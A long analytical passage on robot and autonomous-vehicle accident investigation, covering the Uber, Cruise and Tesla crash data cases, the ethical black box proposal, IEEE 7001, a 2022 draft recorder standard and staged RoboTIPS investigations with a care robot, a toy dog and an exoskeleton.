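Herzberg was walking across the road, but until the last second and a half the software predicted that she would either stay where she was or move along the next lane. It never classified her as a pedestrian. Even a correct classification might not have been enough, because the software also assigned no goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk. It could predict their movement from their speed only if it kept classifying them as pedestrians.

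The DeepLearning.AI article *Blind Spot* recounts that at 1.5 seconds the system planned to steer around what it had classified as a stationary object. The system then reclassified the object as a moving bicycle in the SUV's path, and the plan no longer worked.

Uber had also programmed a delay before emergency braking. For one second the system held back any planned braking while it checked the hazard and looked for another path, or the operator took control. Uber had introduced this delay, called "action suppression", because false alarms could make the vehicle brake violently for no reason. After the second was up, the system would brake hard only if it could avoid the collision without exceeding two limits:

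- a deceleration of 7 metres per second squared
- an increase in deceleration of no more than 5 metres per second squared each second

Otherwise it would sound an alert and slow gradually, leaving the rest to the operator. The alert came about 0.2 seconds before impact. Uber had arranged for Volvo's own automatic emergency braking to switch off whenever the test system was driving, so it was inactive.

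The earlier predictions probably mattered more than the delay, though the delay attracted a lot of attention. From 45 mph, a vehicle braking within both limits needs about 42 metres to stop, a distance it would otherwise cover in a little over two seconds. At 1.2 seconds before impact, the vehicle could not have stopped in time even without the delay. Immediate braking would have reduced the impact speed, but the design did not allow hard braking just to reduce the force of a crash.

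### What the speed data could not explain

The SUV slowed from 45 mph to 39 mph before it hit Herzberg. The NTSB found that most of the slowing was for a right turn that the software had planned at the next junction. An investigator who had only the speeds might think the system had recognised the danger and begun to brake.

Speed and brake data could not show whether a sensor missed Herzberg, the software detected her but predicted the wrong path, or the brakes failed to respond to a command. The log rules out the first and third explanations, because it shows that radar detected her 5.6 seconds before impact and that the system sent no emergency braking command. Better sensors might have made the classifications more consistent, but the clearest faults were the loss of tracking history and the limits on braking, both of which Uber changed after the crash.

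The video alone would have been poor evidence of whether the crash was avoidable. Within days, after watching the SUV's video, Tempe's police chief said the collision would have been difficult to avoid because Herzberg came out of the shadows. But lidar does not depend on street lighting, and the log showed that the system had been tracking her for several seconds.

According to Fortune (2019), Uber later claimed that its revised software would have identified Herzberg correctly and begun controlled braking more than four seconds before the original impact. The claim is plausible because the car first detected her even earlier, but it came from the company whose software was under investigation.

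The log records each classification but not the computation behind it, so investigators can't tell from it why the classification kept changing. It also has no information about why Uber accepted these design choices or relied on one operator. For that the NTSB needed interviews, company documents and evidence about the operator, including phone records showing that she was streaming a television programme. A camera inside the SUV showed her looking down until about a second before impact. Uber could have used such recordings to check on its operators before the crash, but it rarely did. Less than five months before the crash, it had also cut the number of operators in each vehicle from two to one.

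### Cruise's account of its crash

After an air crash, investigators normally take the recorder to a laboratory and read it themselves. In the Tempe case, Uber gave the NTSB a summary of the log and, when asked, a playback of the sensor data. The investigators could examine that output and build their own timeline, but they depended on Uber's cooperation. Winfield and colleagues' example of a family with a care robot involves the same dependence.

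Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, gave an incomplete account of a crash involving one of its robotaxis in San Francisco on 2 October 2023. A human-driven car hit a pedestrian and threw her into the robotaxi's path. The robotaxi braked, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet.

Cruise knew about the dragging by the next morning but left it out of its first written reports to NHTSA. California's Department of Motor Vehicles said the video Cruise showed it on 3 October ended when the vehicle first stopped, and that it learned of the second movement from another agency. Cruise maintained it had shown the department the full video. The department suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October.

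Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate. In January 2024 the firm reported that Cruise staff had tried to show regulators the full video and had relied on it to show the dragging, which they did not mention aloud. The firm said a poor internet connection had probably kept some regulators from seeing the video clearly. It blamed poor leadership and an adversarial attitude to regulators, but did not find that Cruise's leaders had set out to deceive them.

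This account may explain what happened in the meeting, but not the omission from the written reports. In September 2024 Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA a $1.5 million penalty over those reports. Two months later, in an agreement with federal prosecutors, it admitted submitting a false report to influence an investigation and accepted a $500,000 fine.

The log was intact. Exponent, an engineering firm that worked on the inquiry, used Cruise's data to establish that the software had mistaken the collision for a side impact and so tried to pull over instead of staying still. Regulators could not have worked this out from the video, which stopped too early.

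### The crash data in *Benavides v. Tesla*

US law gives the owner or lessee of a car the rights to its EDR data, and Part 563 requires manufacturers to ensure that a tool for downloading the data is commercially available. These provisions do not cover all the other data a car's driver-assistance computer may store or send to its manufacturer.

On 25 April 2019, a Tesla Model S using its Autopilot driver-assistance system went through an intersection in Key Largo, Florida, at about 62 mph. Its driver, George McGee, was reaching for a phone he had dropped. The car hit a parked SUV, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injuring Dillon Angulo, who were both standing beside it.

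Tesla argued that McGee alone was responsible. He had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode Autopilot's control of speed, and he accepted blame from the start. An EDR can support Tesla's point about the accelerator, because it records the accelerator's use. The plaintiffs wanted the more detailed data from the car's computer so they could examine what Autopilot had detected and whether it warned the driver.

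Tesla repeatedly denied having that data. The plaintiffs then hired a forensic expert who found it, and they argued that Tesla had had it all along, according to Value the Markets' *Jury orders Tesla to pay more than $200 million in Autopilot crash*. The Washington Post reported in August 2025 that the expert had recovered the file from the car's Autopilot computer and found signs that the car had sent a copy to Tesla soon after the crash. Tesla said that it had made a mistake and had not thought the data was there.

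A company can obstruct an investigation by hiding a log or by not knowing what data it holds. In this case, the people who needed the data had to pay an expert to prove that it existed, which was possible only because a copy survived in the car.

In August 2025 a jury found Tesla one-third responsible for the crash and ordered it to pay about $243 million, including $200 million in punitive damages. The verdict concerned Autopilot's design and Tesla's warnings, so it did not settle whether the company had deliberately withheld the data. In February 2026 the trial judge refused to overturn the verdict, finding that the evidence "more than supported" the jury's decision (Claims Journal, *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash*, 2026).

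Tesla has appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court. In July, the Washington Legal Foundation (2026) and a coalition led by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) each filed a brief supporting the company. The Chamber lists the appeal as pending. Its summary of its brief covers product liability and the size of the punitive damages, not Tesla's handling of the crash data.

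## The ethical black box proposal and its draft standard, 2017–2022

Detailed logs existed in the Uber, Cruise and Tesla cases, but a care robot or a talking toy may keep none. In July 2017 Alan Winfield, of the University of the West of England in Bristol, and Marina Jirotka, of the University of Oxford, argued that every robot should carry a recorder as standard equipment. Over the next five years they and their colleagues turned the idea into a draft data format. Winfield also led work on an IEEE standard that sets out what a robot should provide to accident investigators.

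### The argument for a recorder

In *The case for an ethical black box*, Winfield and Jirotka (2017) propose a device that continuously records a robot's sensor readings and internal status. They argue that the device will be critical to finding out how and why a robot caused an accident, and therefore essential for deciding who is accountable. They add that robots are unlikely to win public trust without it. They supplied the premises of this argument in later papers.

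The proposal starts from the premise that robots will have accidents. Industrial robots already do, and one US agency counted 61 robot-related deaths between 1992 and 2015. Those robots mostly work behind safety cages with trained operators. Social robots, which Winfield and colleagues define broadly as robots that work among people, have neither safeguard. They move around homes, hospitals and shopping centres, and many of their users are untrained, frail or very young. They can also do harm without injuring anyone, for example when a lonely person comes to believe that the robot cares for them. Winfield and colleagues therefore expect more accidents per robot than in factories. This is a forecast, since they found hardly any data on accidents with social robots. They knew that a security robot had bruised a child's leg in a shopping centre only from a newspaper report. But the case for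 the black box depends only on some accidents happening, which is hard to dispute.

The next premise is that investigators need data from inside the robot. Winfield wrote in Robohub's *Back to Robot Coding part 2* (2021) that without a recorder it will be "more or less impossible" to investigate a robot accident. This would be too strong a claim about accidents in general, since the NTSB explained the Alaska Airlines blowout from physical evidence, without the cockpit audio. But a robot's faults often lie in its software, where they leave no physical evidence, and the only witness may be the person who was hurt. *Ethical governance is essential to building trust in robotics and artificial intelligence* (Winfield and Jirotka, 2018) is more careful, saying that a recorder would "greatly facilitate (although not guarantee)" finding out why a robot made a decision.

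The authors support their claim about trust with the example of airliners, which they argue people trust partly because a crash leads to a thorough and public investigation. They warn that the public could otherwise reject robots, as Europeans rejected genetically modified food in the 1990s. But people also accept cars, even though most car crashes never get that kind of investigation. The authors also cite a 2014 European survey in which 82 per cent of people with experience of robots viewed them positively, compared with 60 per cent of people without. This suggests that familiarity may matter more than recorders, though people who like robots are also more likely to seek them out.

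The claim about accountability fits poorly with aviation's practice of keeping safety investigation separate from the search for blame, because a recorder meant to establish responsibility would serve both purposes. The robot's maker decides what the software logs, and a maker who expects the log to be used as evidence in court has a reason to record as little as possible, even though fear of a lawsuit would not affect the robot itself.

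The proposal covers every robot, and Jirotka's *Responsible robotics*, written for the German research institute bidt, extends it to "all robots (and some AIs)". The case is much stronger for a care robot than for a household vacuum cleaner, and the 2022 draft standard covers only social robots.

### Recording ethical decisions

The word "ethical" refers to the people who deploy the robot. In the 2022 draft, Winfield and colleagues explain that they chose the word to stress that deploying a social robot without a recorder would be irresponsible. The device mostly stores data such as wheel positions and sensor readings, and many of the accidents it could help explain, such as someone tripping over a parked robot, involve no ethical reasoning by the machine.

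The name "ethical black box" seems to have caused some confusion. The *Responsible AI Pattern Catalogue* (2022), a collection of practices for AI developers, lists it as a design pattern and describes it as challenging because developers must first identify the "ethical metrics" to collect. The draft standard does not require such metrics.

Some robots, however, would have an ethical governor, which is software that checks a robot's possible actions against ethical rules before the robot acts. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (Charisi, Dennis et al., 2017), which Winfield co-wrote, proposes that the black box store the governor's internal states from the moments before an accident, so that an investigator could discover "exactly why the robot made an incorrect decision".

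The paper describes one kind of governor for which this could work. Its programmers rank abstract principles, such as doing no harm and not damaging property, in order of importance. Other parts of the system label each possible action with the principles it would violate, and the governor picks the action with the least serious violation. Suppose the robot runs over a patient's foot to avoid knocking over a vase. The log could show that the software never evaluated stopping as an option, that it failed to label the chosen path as harmful, or that someone had ranked not damaging property above doing no harm. An engineer would fix each fault differently.

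That is possible because people wrote the rules down. A robot can also learn its ethics from examples, and then there may be no readable rule to log. The same paper warns that when a system weighs very many learned features, any explanation short enough for a person to follow is partly inaccurate or false. Recording "exactly why" a robot acted is therefore realistic only for governors with explicit rules. Charisi and her co-authors left open which data the recorder should store, how often and for how long, and how to keep them private.

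### What IEEE 7001 offers accident investigators

IEEE 7001 is a standard for the transparency of autonomous systems, including robots, chatbots and loan software. *IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth and colleagues, 2021) describes the draft standard. The draft defines transparency as an honest transfer of information about the causes of a system's behaviour, in a form the recipient can understand. Because recipients differ, the drafters wrote separate scales for users, the public, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers and expert witnesses. Each scale runs from 0, for no transparency, to 5.

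For robots, the scale for accident investigators looks like this in abridged form:

| Level | What investigators get |
|---|---|
| 1 | A recording of the situation around the robot before and during the accident, which they can play back |
| 2 | A log of sensor inputs, user commands and actuator outputs, with dates and times |
| 3 | The same log in an open or industry standard format, with the robot's high-level decisions |
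| 4 | The reasons for those decisions |
| 5 | Tools from the designers for visualising the log |

Each level includes the ones below it. The drafters thought level 2 would be technically easy, though few robots had such a log. Most robots could not meet level 3 in 2021 because nobody had yet published a standard log format for robots in general. Level 4 requires access to processes inside the robot's control system that its programming interface does not normally expose.

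The scale describes what a good recorder would offer, but the standard does not require one. A system complies if it reaches level 1 for any of the five groups. For users, level 1 is a manual that explains how the robot behaves, so a robot with a manual and no recorder complies. The drafters say that claiming compliance without giving the levels is misleading, and they want makers to list the level reached for each group. They also expect makers to choose their levels after an ethical risk assessment, with higher levels for more dangerous systems.

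Two invented products illustrate this. RoboTED is a teddy bear with cameras for eyes and an internet connection for its conversation. It reaches level 2 for investigators, but only on the assumption that its designers followed a risk assessment and added a data recorder. The other is a hospital vacuum cleaner. Its makers aim for level 3 and skip level 4 because the machine has few behaviours and does not learn. That is sensible, since an engineer could probably work out from the sensor readings why it made such a simple decision.

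The makers of the vacuum cleaner also promise that its log will contain no personal data. But level 3 includes level 1, which requires recording the robot's surroundings, and on a hospital ward those include patients. A distance sensor might meet both requirements where a camera would not. The drafters acknowledge that transparency and privacy can conflict, but the example does not address the problem.

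The draft became IEEE Standard 7001-2021, according to UWE Bristol's *Responsible robots*. At least one research group has since used it. *Physiological data for affective computing in HRI with anthropomorphic service robots* describes an experiment in which researchers based a robot's explanations and warning signs on the standard's provisions for users and bystanders rather than those for investigators.

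### The draft standard of 2022

In May 2022 Winfield and colleagues published draft 0.1 of an open standard for ethical black boxes in social robots. Anyone may read and use it for free, and they asked for comments on it, as internet engineers do with their early drafts. The draft specifies which data a recorder holds and in what format. The recorder could be a module inside the robot's own software, a separate program connected over a network, or a separate physical device, but the draft does not cover the hardware.

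The recorder keeps three types of record. Each has a two-letter label, its own size, a date, a time and a checksum, a short code that a program calculates from the contents. The rest depends on the type:

| Record | Number | Further required fields | Examples of optional fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta data (MD) | One | Robot's name and manufacturer; name and contact details of a responsible person; name and version of the recorder | Robot's version, serial number and operator |
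| Data data (DD) | One | Number of robot data records; where the next one goes; dates and times of the oldest and newest | Fields the maker defines |
| Robot data (RD) | As many as fit | The time on the robot's own clock | Everything the robot sensed, decided and did |

The recorder stores robot data records in order until the memory is full, then overwrites the oldest with new ones. The robot's clock time has its own field because it may differ from the recorder's. An investigator can use both times to line up the log with other evidence.

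Most of the optional fields hold readings from particular parts, such as touch sensors, gyroscopes and the battery. Each motor has separate fields for the position the software commanded and the position the motor actually reached. If a robot's arm hits someone, investigators could compare the two to see whether the software commanded the movement. Investigators of the 737 rudder cases could not make this comparison.

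Other fields hold sound clips, still pictures, the user's commands and the robot's replies. The commands are worth recording because, in a Finnish study of 25 severe accidents with industrial robots and similar machines, only about a fifth happened while the machine was running undisturbed. Winfield and colleagues cite the study in their 2020 chapter on robot accidents.

The decision field, which the draft abbreviates to decC, has two parts. A four-digit code stands for what the robot has decided to do next, such as stop, turn left or speak a warning. A piece of text can then give the reason, or the maker can leave it empty. The authors' example record comes from a simple two-wheeled robot with eight infrared sensors. Shortened, it looks like this:

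| Field | Stored value | Authors' explanation |
|---|---|---|
| RD | (label only) | Robot data record |
| ebbD | 2022:04:20 | Date |
| ebbT | 16:40:20:000 | Time |
| actV | 001:-175.54 | Left wheel angle |
| actV | 002:102.09 | Right wheel angle |
| irSe | 006:0.23 | Infrared sensor 6 |
| irSe | 007:0.15 | Infrared sensor 7 |
| decC | 0020:obstacle detected | Turning left to avoid an obstacle on the right |
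| wifi | 1:255 | Connected, good signal |
| chkS | CFA3569A | Checksum |

The other six infrared sensors all read 0.05, so the higher readings from sensors 6 and 7 fit the stated reason. But the record contains only "obstacle detected" and the number 0020. The robot's left turn and the obstacle's position on its right appear only in the paper's explanation. An investigator would need the maker's list of codes and a sensor diagram to learn either.

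The example also breaks the draft's own rules. It lacks the required field for the robot's clock time, and its wifi signal of 255 exceeds the two digits allowed. The rules call for a 64-bit checksum, but the eight characters provided can hold only 32 bits. In another example, a user's "Run" command has the same time stamp as an earlier "Halt", although the neighbouring records indicate that it came about 12 seconds later. Such errors are unsurprising in a version 0.1, and Winfield himself called the draft incomplete in Robohub's *A draft open standard for an Ethical Black Box* (2022). They are still worth fixing, because a program that enforced the rules would reject the draft's own example.

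### How much memory a robot needs

The draft suggests saving motor and short-range sensor data every two seconds and a camera picture every ten seconds. The recorder stores pictures as hexadecimal text, which uses two characters for every byte, so the draft's example picture of 307,200 bytes takes up 614,400 bytes.

To match a flight data recorder's 25 hours, or 90,000 seconds, a robot with one camera would save 9,000 pictures:

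9,000 × 614,400 bytes ≈ 5.5 GB

The motor and sensor data add little to this. At an assumed 250 bytes per record, 45,000 records take about 11 MB. Continuous speech-quality audio, at 16,000 two-byte samples a second, would take another 5.8 GB as hexadecimal text. The total is about 11 GB, which fits on an ordinary memory card. The real total could be well below that, because the published picture size looks like that of an uncompressed grey image, with one byte for each of its 307,200 pixels (640 by 480), while the draft calls for compressed JPEG. Storing plain bytes instead of text would then halve the remaining size.

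Storage limits therefore do not justify the two-second interval. A robot moving at half a metre per second covers a metre in that time, so it could bump into someone and back away between two records. Saving the data ten times a second, as the new US rule for cars requires, would take about 225 MB for 25 hours, a small fraction of the space the pictures need. The proposal gives two seconds only as a possible default, and makers can choose a shorter interval.

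The draft also sets no minimum recording time. Each maker decides how many records to keep based on the available memory, so a robot with room for only ten minutes would conform. The draft also has no provision for stopping the overwriting after an accident. In the proposal's story of the woman who falls at home, the robot is still wandering around when help arrives, so it would still be recording over its oldest data.

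Records of very different lengths create another problem. A picture takes up over 2,000 times as much space as a motor record, so writing a picture in place of a motor record would also overwrite many of the records after it. The paper doesn't explain how to prevent this. Giving every record enough room for a picture would solve the problem, but 25 hours of motor data would then take up about 28 GB instead of 11 MB.

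### Testing the design

The draft's largest gap is that, apart from the standard heading and the checksum, it requires a robot data record to contain only the time on the robot's clock. A recorder that stored nothing but times would technically comply. Most fields are optional because robots differ, and many have no gyroscope or camera. But the decision field is optional too, even though the authors describe every robot as making decisions. A maker who follows the draft but leaves out decisions can get no further than level 2 of IEEE 7001, because level 3 requires them. A later version could always require the decision field, and require each other field when the robot has the corresponding part.

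Even where a maker fills in the field, the maker or operator decides what the codes mean, and the draft has no place to store the list of codes with the log. If the company has closed or will not cooperate, an investigator may be left with numbers such as 0020 and no key to them. Charisi and colleagues foresaw a related problem, that makers may treat how a robot reaches ethical decisions as a trade secret. The text that gives the reason is only as reliable as the program that writes it, and with neural networks it is much harder to tell whether the stated reason is the real one. The serial number and version are also optional, although an investigator would want both when comparing a faulty robot with others of the same model.

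The draft standard's checksum can reveal accidental damage, because a record changed by a memory fault no longer matches it. But the draft specifies a non-cryptographic function with no secret key, so anyone who edits a record can calculate a new checksum to match. The draft defines the black box as a system for "securely" recording data, yet it includes no encryption and no way to detect deliberate changes. Logs that reveal such edits exist, and developers have since built them for AI agents.

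Winfield and colleagues' 2020 chapter describes a rugged unit that survives accidents, but the 2022 draft leaves out the hardware. Its software module could run on the robot's own computer, and would then stop when that computer crashed or lost power. *Deploying Robots in Everyday Environments* (2022) describes a "robotic black box" in a separate device with its own power supply. It reads the data passing between the robot's parts and converts them to a common format. To move it to another robot, engineers change a configuration file and add filters for any new kinds of data. Such a device costs more than a software module, but it could keep running and record a crash of the robot's computer.

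The draft requires data to flow only from the robot to the recorder, so that the recorder cannot affect the robot's operation. A device that only listens is also the simplest way to meet this requirement. For one of his prototypes, though, Winfield expected the recorder to request data over a network and a program on the robot to send it back. Answering these requests takes some of the robot's computing time, which has some effect on a small robot, though probably a slight one.

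One benefit claimed in the draft more openly breaks the rule that the recorder is passive. The robot would use its log to answer a user who asks "Why did you just do that?", a capability IEEE 7001 also specifies at level 3 of its scale for users. To answer, the robot's control system would have to read its own black box, which a footnote in the draft acknowledges is a violation of the rule. A slow or corrupted log could then interfere with the robot. Makers could avoid the problem by having a separate program read a copy of the log and answer the user on a phone or tablet.

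### Recordings made in the home

Unlike a cockpit recorder, which records professionals at work, a home robot's recorder records people in their kitchens and bedrooms. Winkle, Jirotka and colleagues (2020), in *What Could Possibly Go Wrong?*, considered what a recorder would need to store for an 85-year-old woman living alone in a one-bedroom flat. Their list includes video from the robot, recordings of its conversations with her, data from sensors around the flat on her position and condition, and the robot's own assessment of her condition. They expected her exchanges with the robot to be crucial to any investigation.

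A camera taking one picture every ten seconds would produce 8,640 pictures a day inside the flat. Some would show carers or relatives who never agreed to be photographed. Children's toys also raise privacy problems. IEEE 7001's drafters note that a toy's explanation of its behaviour might reveal personal information about the child.

Overwriting gives some protection, because the recorder soon erases an uneventful day, but only if nobody copies the data first. The draft also recommends the log to designers and operators for debugging and improving their robots, which gives a company a reason to collect recordings from homes where no accident has happened. The draft has no rules about who may read, copy or delete the recordings. Pilots have special legal protection for cockpit recordings, and many still worry about leaks. The woman in the flat would have to rely on general privacy law and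 her contract with the company.

Storing less data, the obvious remedy, can remove the evidence that matters. If the robot in the paper's story kept only its own conclusions, the log might show that it had classified the woman as resting, but not whether she was out of the camera's view or lying in plain sight on the floor. Saving pictures only in an emergency would also fail, because the robot did not recognise the emergency. Keeping pictures for an hour and other data for a day would be a reasonable compromise in many homes, but if the neighbour did not call until the evening, the pictures would be gone.

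It may be better to store the pictures and sound in encrypted form, with the key held by someone other than the manufacturer. Investigators could then open the recording after an accident, but the company could not browse it in the meantime. Someone would still have to decide who holds the key and what counts as an accident, and the family might want access even when an investigator sees no reason to look.

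### Prototypes and uptake

Winfield wrote the first code for a general-purpose recorder in February 2021, for the e-puck, a small two-wheeled robot. His first version covered two motors, eight infrared sensors, the battery level and a decision code, but left out the robot's camera and accelerometer for the time being. In one of his examples, the decision code 2 stands for a left turn and is followed by the angle, 40 degrees, and the reason, "avoid obstacle right".

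Most of the module was meant to work on any robot. For each new type, a programmer would have to write only the list of data to record and the function that fetches them. By May 2022 the team had also built a recorder for another robot, the MIRO. The work was part of RoboTIPS, a five-year project with British public research funding, which also staged accidents to test whether investigators could use the recordings.

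The project also took the draft to politicians, at a roundtable with the All-Party Parliamentary Group on Data Analytics, an informal group of members of the British Parliament. The meeting took place on 9 February, probably in 2023. (The University of Oxford's account gives no year, but the draft dates from May 2022.) Lord Holmes of Richmond chaired the meeting, where Winfield, Jirotka and Lord Clement-Jones spoke to robotics experts and policymakers. The university reported no commitment to legislate.

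When Winfield released draft 0.1, he promised further versions, but none appears to have followed. No regulator seems to require robots to carry an ethical black box either. Winfield and his co-authors had hoped that manufacturers would develop and sell general-purpose recorders and that regulators would demand them. Manufacturers and regulators may have been waiting for each other, since a manufacturer gains little from fitting a device that could help prove its product at fault, and a regulator can hardly require one on the basis of an unfinished draft.

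## Staged robot accidents that tested the recorder, 2020–2024

No published investigation of a real accident seems to have relied on an ethical black box, so the RoboTIPS project used invented accidents instead. In 2020 the researchers worked through one on paper. Between 2022 and 2024 they staged three investigations in which some volunteers played the witnesses and others tried to find the cause.

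### Why-because analysis

In their 2020 chapter on robot accidents, Winfield and colleagues adopted why-because analysis, a method that the computer scientist Peter Ladkin and others had developed for systems that combine people and machines. Investigators gather the evidence, extract the facts and list each fact with what it helped cause. The list includes "unevents", which are things that should have happened but did not, such as an alarm that never sounded.

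The investigators then agree on what the accident was and put it at the top of a diagram called a why-because graph. They work downwards, asking at each step why the event above happened. They remove a link if the effect would have occurred without the cause. At San Francisco, for example, the Air Canada crew would probably not have lined up with the taxiway if the parallel runway had been open and lit, so the runway's closure would stay in the graph.

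A finished graph can be formally proved correct, but the proof covers only the reasoning, not the facts it relies on. According to the chapter, witnesses can be unreliable, and investigators should check their accounts against forensic evidence.

### The case of Rose

The chapter applies the method to the story of Rose, the woman who falls at home. Her flat in a retirement complex has sensors that detect her movements and send the data to the robot through a wireless hub. Rose remembers climbing on a chair to reach a high cupboard and slipping, but nothing after that. Her neighbour Barbara was too shocked to notice the robot. A paramedic saw it moving between the living area and the kitchen for no apparent reason.

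The robot's log for the previous 24 hours shows that the robot kept losing its connection to the hub, including at the time of the fall, and that its camera and other navigation sensors were producing faulty data. The log has no entry for the fall, but it records several requests for help, which the robot spoke aloud because it could not reach the hub. Rose probably did not understand the problem. No witness mentions the requests or the lost connection, and an intermittent fault might have disappeared by the time anyone examined the robot.

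The investigators could not tell from the log why the sensors were faulty. Michelle, a cleaner, told them that her weekly routine included wiping the whole robot with disinfectant, as the complex required. They concluded that repeated wiping had almost certainly damaged the sensors. A 24-hour log would not show a decline over weeks or months, so without her account they might have suspected a manufacturing fault. They also learned from interviews that Rose had not put on her fall-alarm bracelet that day, and her doctor reported that she had recently become more forgetful.

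The two accidents at the top of the finished graph are Rose's fall, which the robot did not cause, and the robot's failure to raise the alarm. A relative who hears that Rose was on the floor while the robot wandered around might easily blame the robot for both.

The robot could have learned of the fall in four ways, and all of them failed:

| How the robot could have learned of the fall | Why it failed | Main evidence |
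|---|---|---|
| Rose calls out | She was too weak for the robot to hear her from more than two metres away | Paramedics |
| The robot's own sensors detect the fall | Disinfectant had damaged them | Log and cleaner |
| Sensors around the flat report it | The robot had lost its connection to the hub | Log |
| Rose's bracelet reports it | She had forgotten to put it on, and its signal also went through the hub | Interviews and the system's design |

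Even if the robot had heard Rose or detected her fall, it could not have passed on the alarm without the hub. This is a problem for the method, because if the cleaner had never used disinfectant, the robot might have detected the fall but still could not have called anyone. By the method's own test, then, the disinfectant did not cause the failure, and neither did the forgotten bracelet. The chapter sensibly keeps both in the graph, because a safety investigator wants to find every weak defence, including those that made no difference this time. But this means testing each cause against the failure of one route rather than against the missing alarm.

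The disinfectant may have mattered after all, because the connection was intermittent. If it came back while Rose was still on the floor, a robot with working sensors could have called for help then. None of the witnesses could say whether the connection came back in time, but the times in the log could show this.

The investigators made six recommendations, in this order of priority:

1. Give the robot a backup connection through the mobile phone network.
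2. Have it report a lost connection to a maintenance engineer instead of to Rose.
3. Let the hub make emergency calls by landline, so that the bracelet no longer depends on the robot.
4. Make the robot's microphones more sensitive.
5. Have the robot remind Rose each day to put on the bracelet.
6. Advise the cleaner not to use disinfectant on the robot.

The order fits the analysis because the first three deal with the connection that every route depended on. The last would solve one problem but bring back the risk of infection, which the complex had the robot disinfected to control. Sensors that tolerate disinfectant would be better.

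The case illustrates how an investigation might go, but it is not evidence that recorders work, because the same people invented the accident, the witness statements and the contents of the log.

### Trials with a care robot and a toy dog

Winkle and colleagues planned in 2020 to stage Rose's accident in a model flat at the Bristol Robotics Laboratory to get more realistic evidence. The people playing the neighbour and the paramedic would not know what they would find, so they would have to describe it from memory, as real witnesses do. The investigators would get the witness statements and the log and have one day to reach preliminary findings. The plan excluded the project's researchers from the investigation team.

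The pandemic then closed the laboratory. In the meantime, the project tried out the interviews online, with participants acting as witnesses to a robot accident. *Role-Play as Responsible Robotics* (Webb, Dumitru and colleagues, 2021) describes these trials.

The team ran a pilot in April 2022 with Pepper, a wheeled humanoid robot. The five volunteers from the laboratory were all men, so the team renamed the character Rose as Ross. Two Oxford researchers investigated the staged accident, and Winfield reported on his blog that they correctly deduced the robot's role. He withheld the details because the team planned to stage the same accident again with new volunteers.

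The full trial followed on 15 July. According to RoboTIPS (2025), its two investigators, one an expert in accident investigation and the other in robot safety, also correctly deduced the robot's role. The project promised a full report in a journal, but its list of *publications and useful links* includes no paper with a matching title. Without that report, outsiders can't tell which conclusions came from the log and which from the witnesses.

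In June 2023 the team used a scenario about a toy robot dog. In it, a girl's attachment to the dog becomes an addiction and a source of stress, and a software virus changes the dog's behaviour. For ethical and practical reasons, the volunteers acted out only the investigation, not the harm to the girl. RoboTIPS reports that the investigators found the cause of the dog's misbehaviour from the testimony and the log. Investigators can use a log to find out when a robot began to behave differently, but they have to rely mostly on the child and the people around her for evidence of her distress.

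### The exoskeleton trial

The team had expected to base its third accident on an autonomous vehicle, but instead chose an exoskeleton, a powered frame that a person wears to assist their movements. The trial used a 6.2 kg model from Tribonix that powers the bending of the elbows and helps the wearer lift up to 6 kg. Sensors detect electrical activity in the biceps and triceps, which the control system uses to determine when to drive the elbow motors.

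In *A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation*, Winfield, Webb and colleagues (2024) describe the recorder they built for the exoskeleton. Once a second, the exoskeleton sent 12 values over Bluetooth to a laptop, which stored them. Six covered the muscle sensors and the control system's decisions, and the other six were the position, torque and temperature of each elbow.

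The story takes place in a warehouse, where Paul, who wears the exoskeleton, is shelving heavy boxes while Mike supervises him. They argue and scuffle, and Mike falls and hurts his back. Mike says that Paul used the exoskeleton's strength to push him on purpose. Paul says that Mike was goading him, and denies pushing him. After Mike goes home, Paul ignores advice to take a break and keeps working unsupervised. A box then falls on his face and knocks him unconscious. He later says that the exoskeleton stopped responding and kept him from protecting himself with his hands.

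Volunteers acted this out on 21 February 2024. Only the man playing Paul knew the whole story. The others knew their own roles, waited in a side room until the stage manager called them, and made up their lines. The method included a pause at the moment of any injury, so the team could help the volunteer safely into position.

The two investigators, Carl Macrae and Jack Hughes, arrived afterwards, knowing only the type of robot involved. Macrae is a professor at the University of Nottingham and an authority on accident investigation in aviation and healthcare. The investigators inspected the scene and the exoskeleton, interviewed the witnesses and then read the log. They soon realised that there had been two accidents.

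The log showed no movement of the exoskeleton's arms during the scuffle, which suggested that Paul might not have pushed Mike. But a fault that day had kept the muscle-sensor data out of the log, so the investigators could not be confident. The elbow data was weak evidence anyway, because a person can shove someone with the shoulder or with straight arms, and a quick push could begin and end between two readings a second apart. Muscle data would not have shown whether Paul meant to knock Mike over, but it would have helped show whether he was exerting force, much as force sensors on the control columns would have helped in the EgyptAir case.

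**Paul's fall.** All the values in the log went to zero when Paul fell. The investigators concluded that the exoskeleton had lost power while he was lifting a box. The paramedic's testimony that the frame was too stiff to move Paul's injured arm supported this.

The stated cause was correct, because the organisers had deliberately disconnected the power. For safety, they did this while the volunteer was not moving a box, so the finding fits the story rather than what physically happened. The elbow readings just before the zeros might have revealed the difference, and in a real accident such a mismatch between log and testimony would be worth investigating.

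The paper reports high confidence in the findings about the fall but low confidence in those about the scuffle. An apparent earlier draft by Winfield and colleagues has "reasonable confidence" for the scuffle, and the Responsible Technology Institute's *Successful accident investigation for RoboTIPS project* says the investigators deduced what happened "with reasonable accuracy". "Low" is the better description because the investigators could not settle the main question about the scuffle.

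They made four recommendations:

- Co-workers must keep a minimum safe distance from the person wearing the exoskeleton.
- Workers must obey a senior manager who tells them to stop or to wait for a supervisor.
- The exoskeleton needs a fail-safe so that it cannot freeze under load when the power fails.
- An alarm should warn the wearer if the muscle sensors fail.

The first two recommendations address the behaviour of Paul and his colleagues and draw little on the log. The alarm recommendation, which is missing from the earlier draft, seems to come from the fault on the day of the trial. The alarm would have warned the wearer only if the sensors had failed. If the sensors were working but their data never reached the log, the recorder needed the alarm.

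### Problems with reading the log

The trial showed more about the recorder's defects than about its benefits, because one failure is enough to reveal a weakness in a design.

Winfield and colleagues call the zeros "clear and unambiguous evidence" of a power loss, but later acknowledge that a faulty recorder could also produce a record of all zeros. At least some of the zeros cannot have been real measurements, since a motor does not cool to zero degrees in a second. They probably appeared because no data was arriving.

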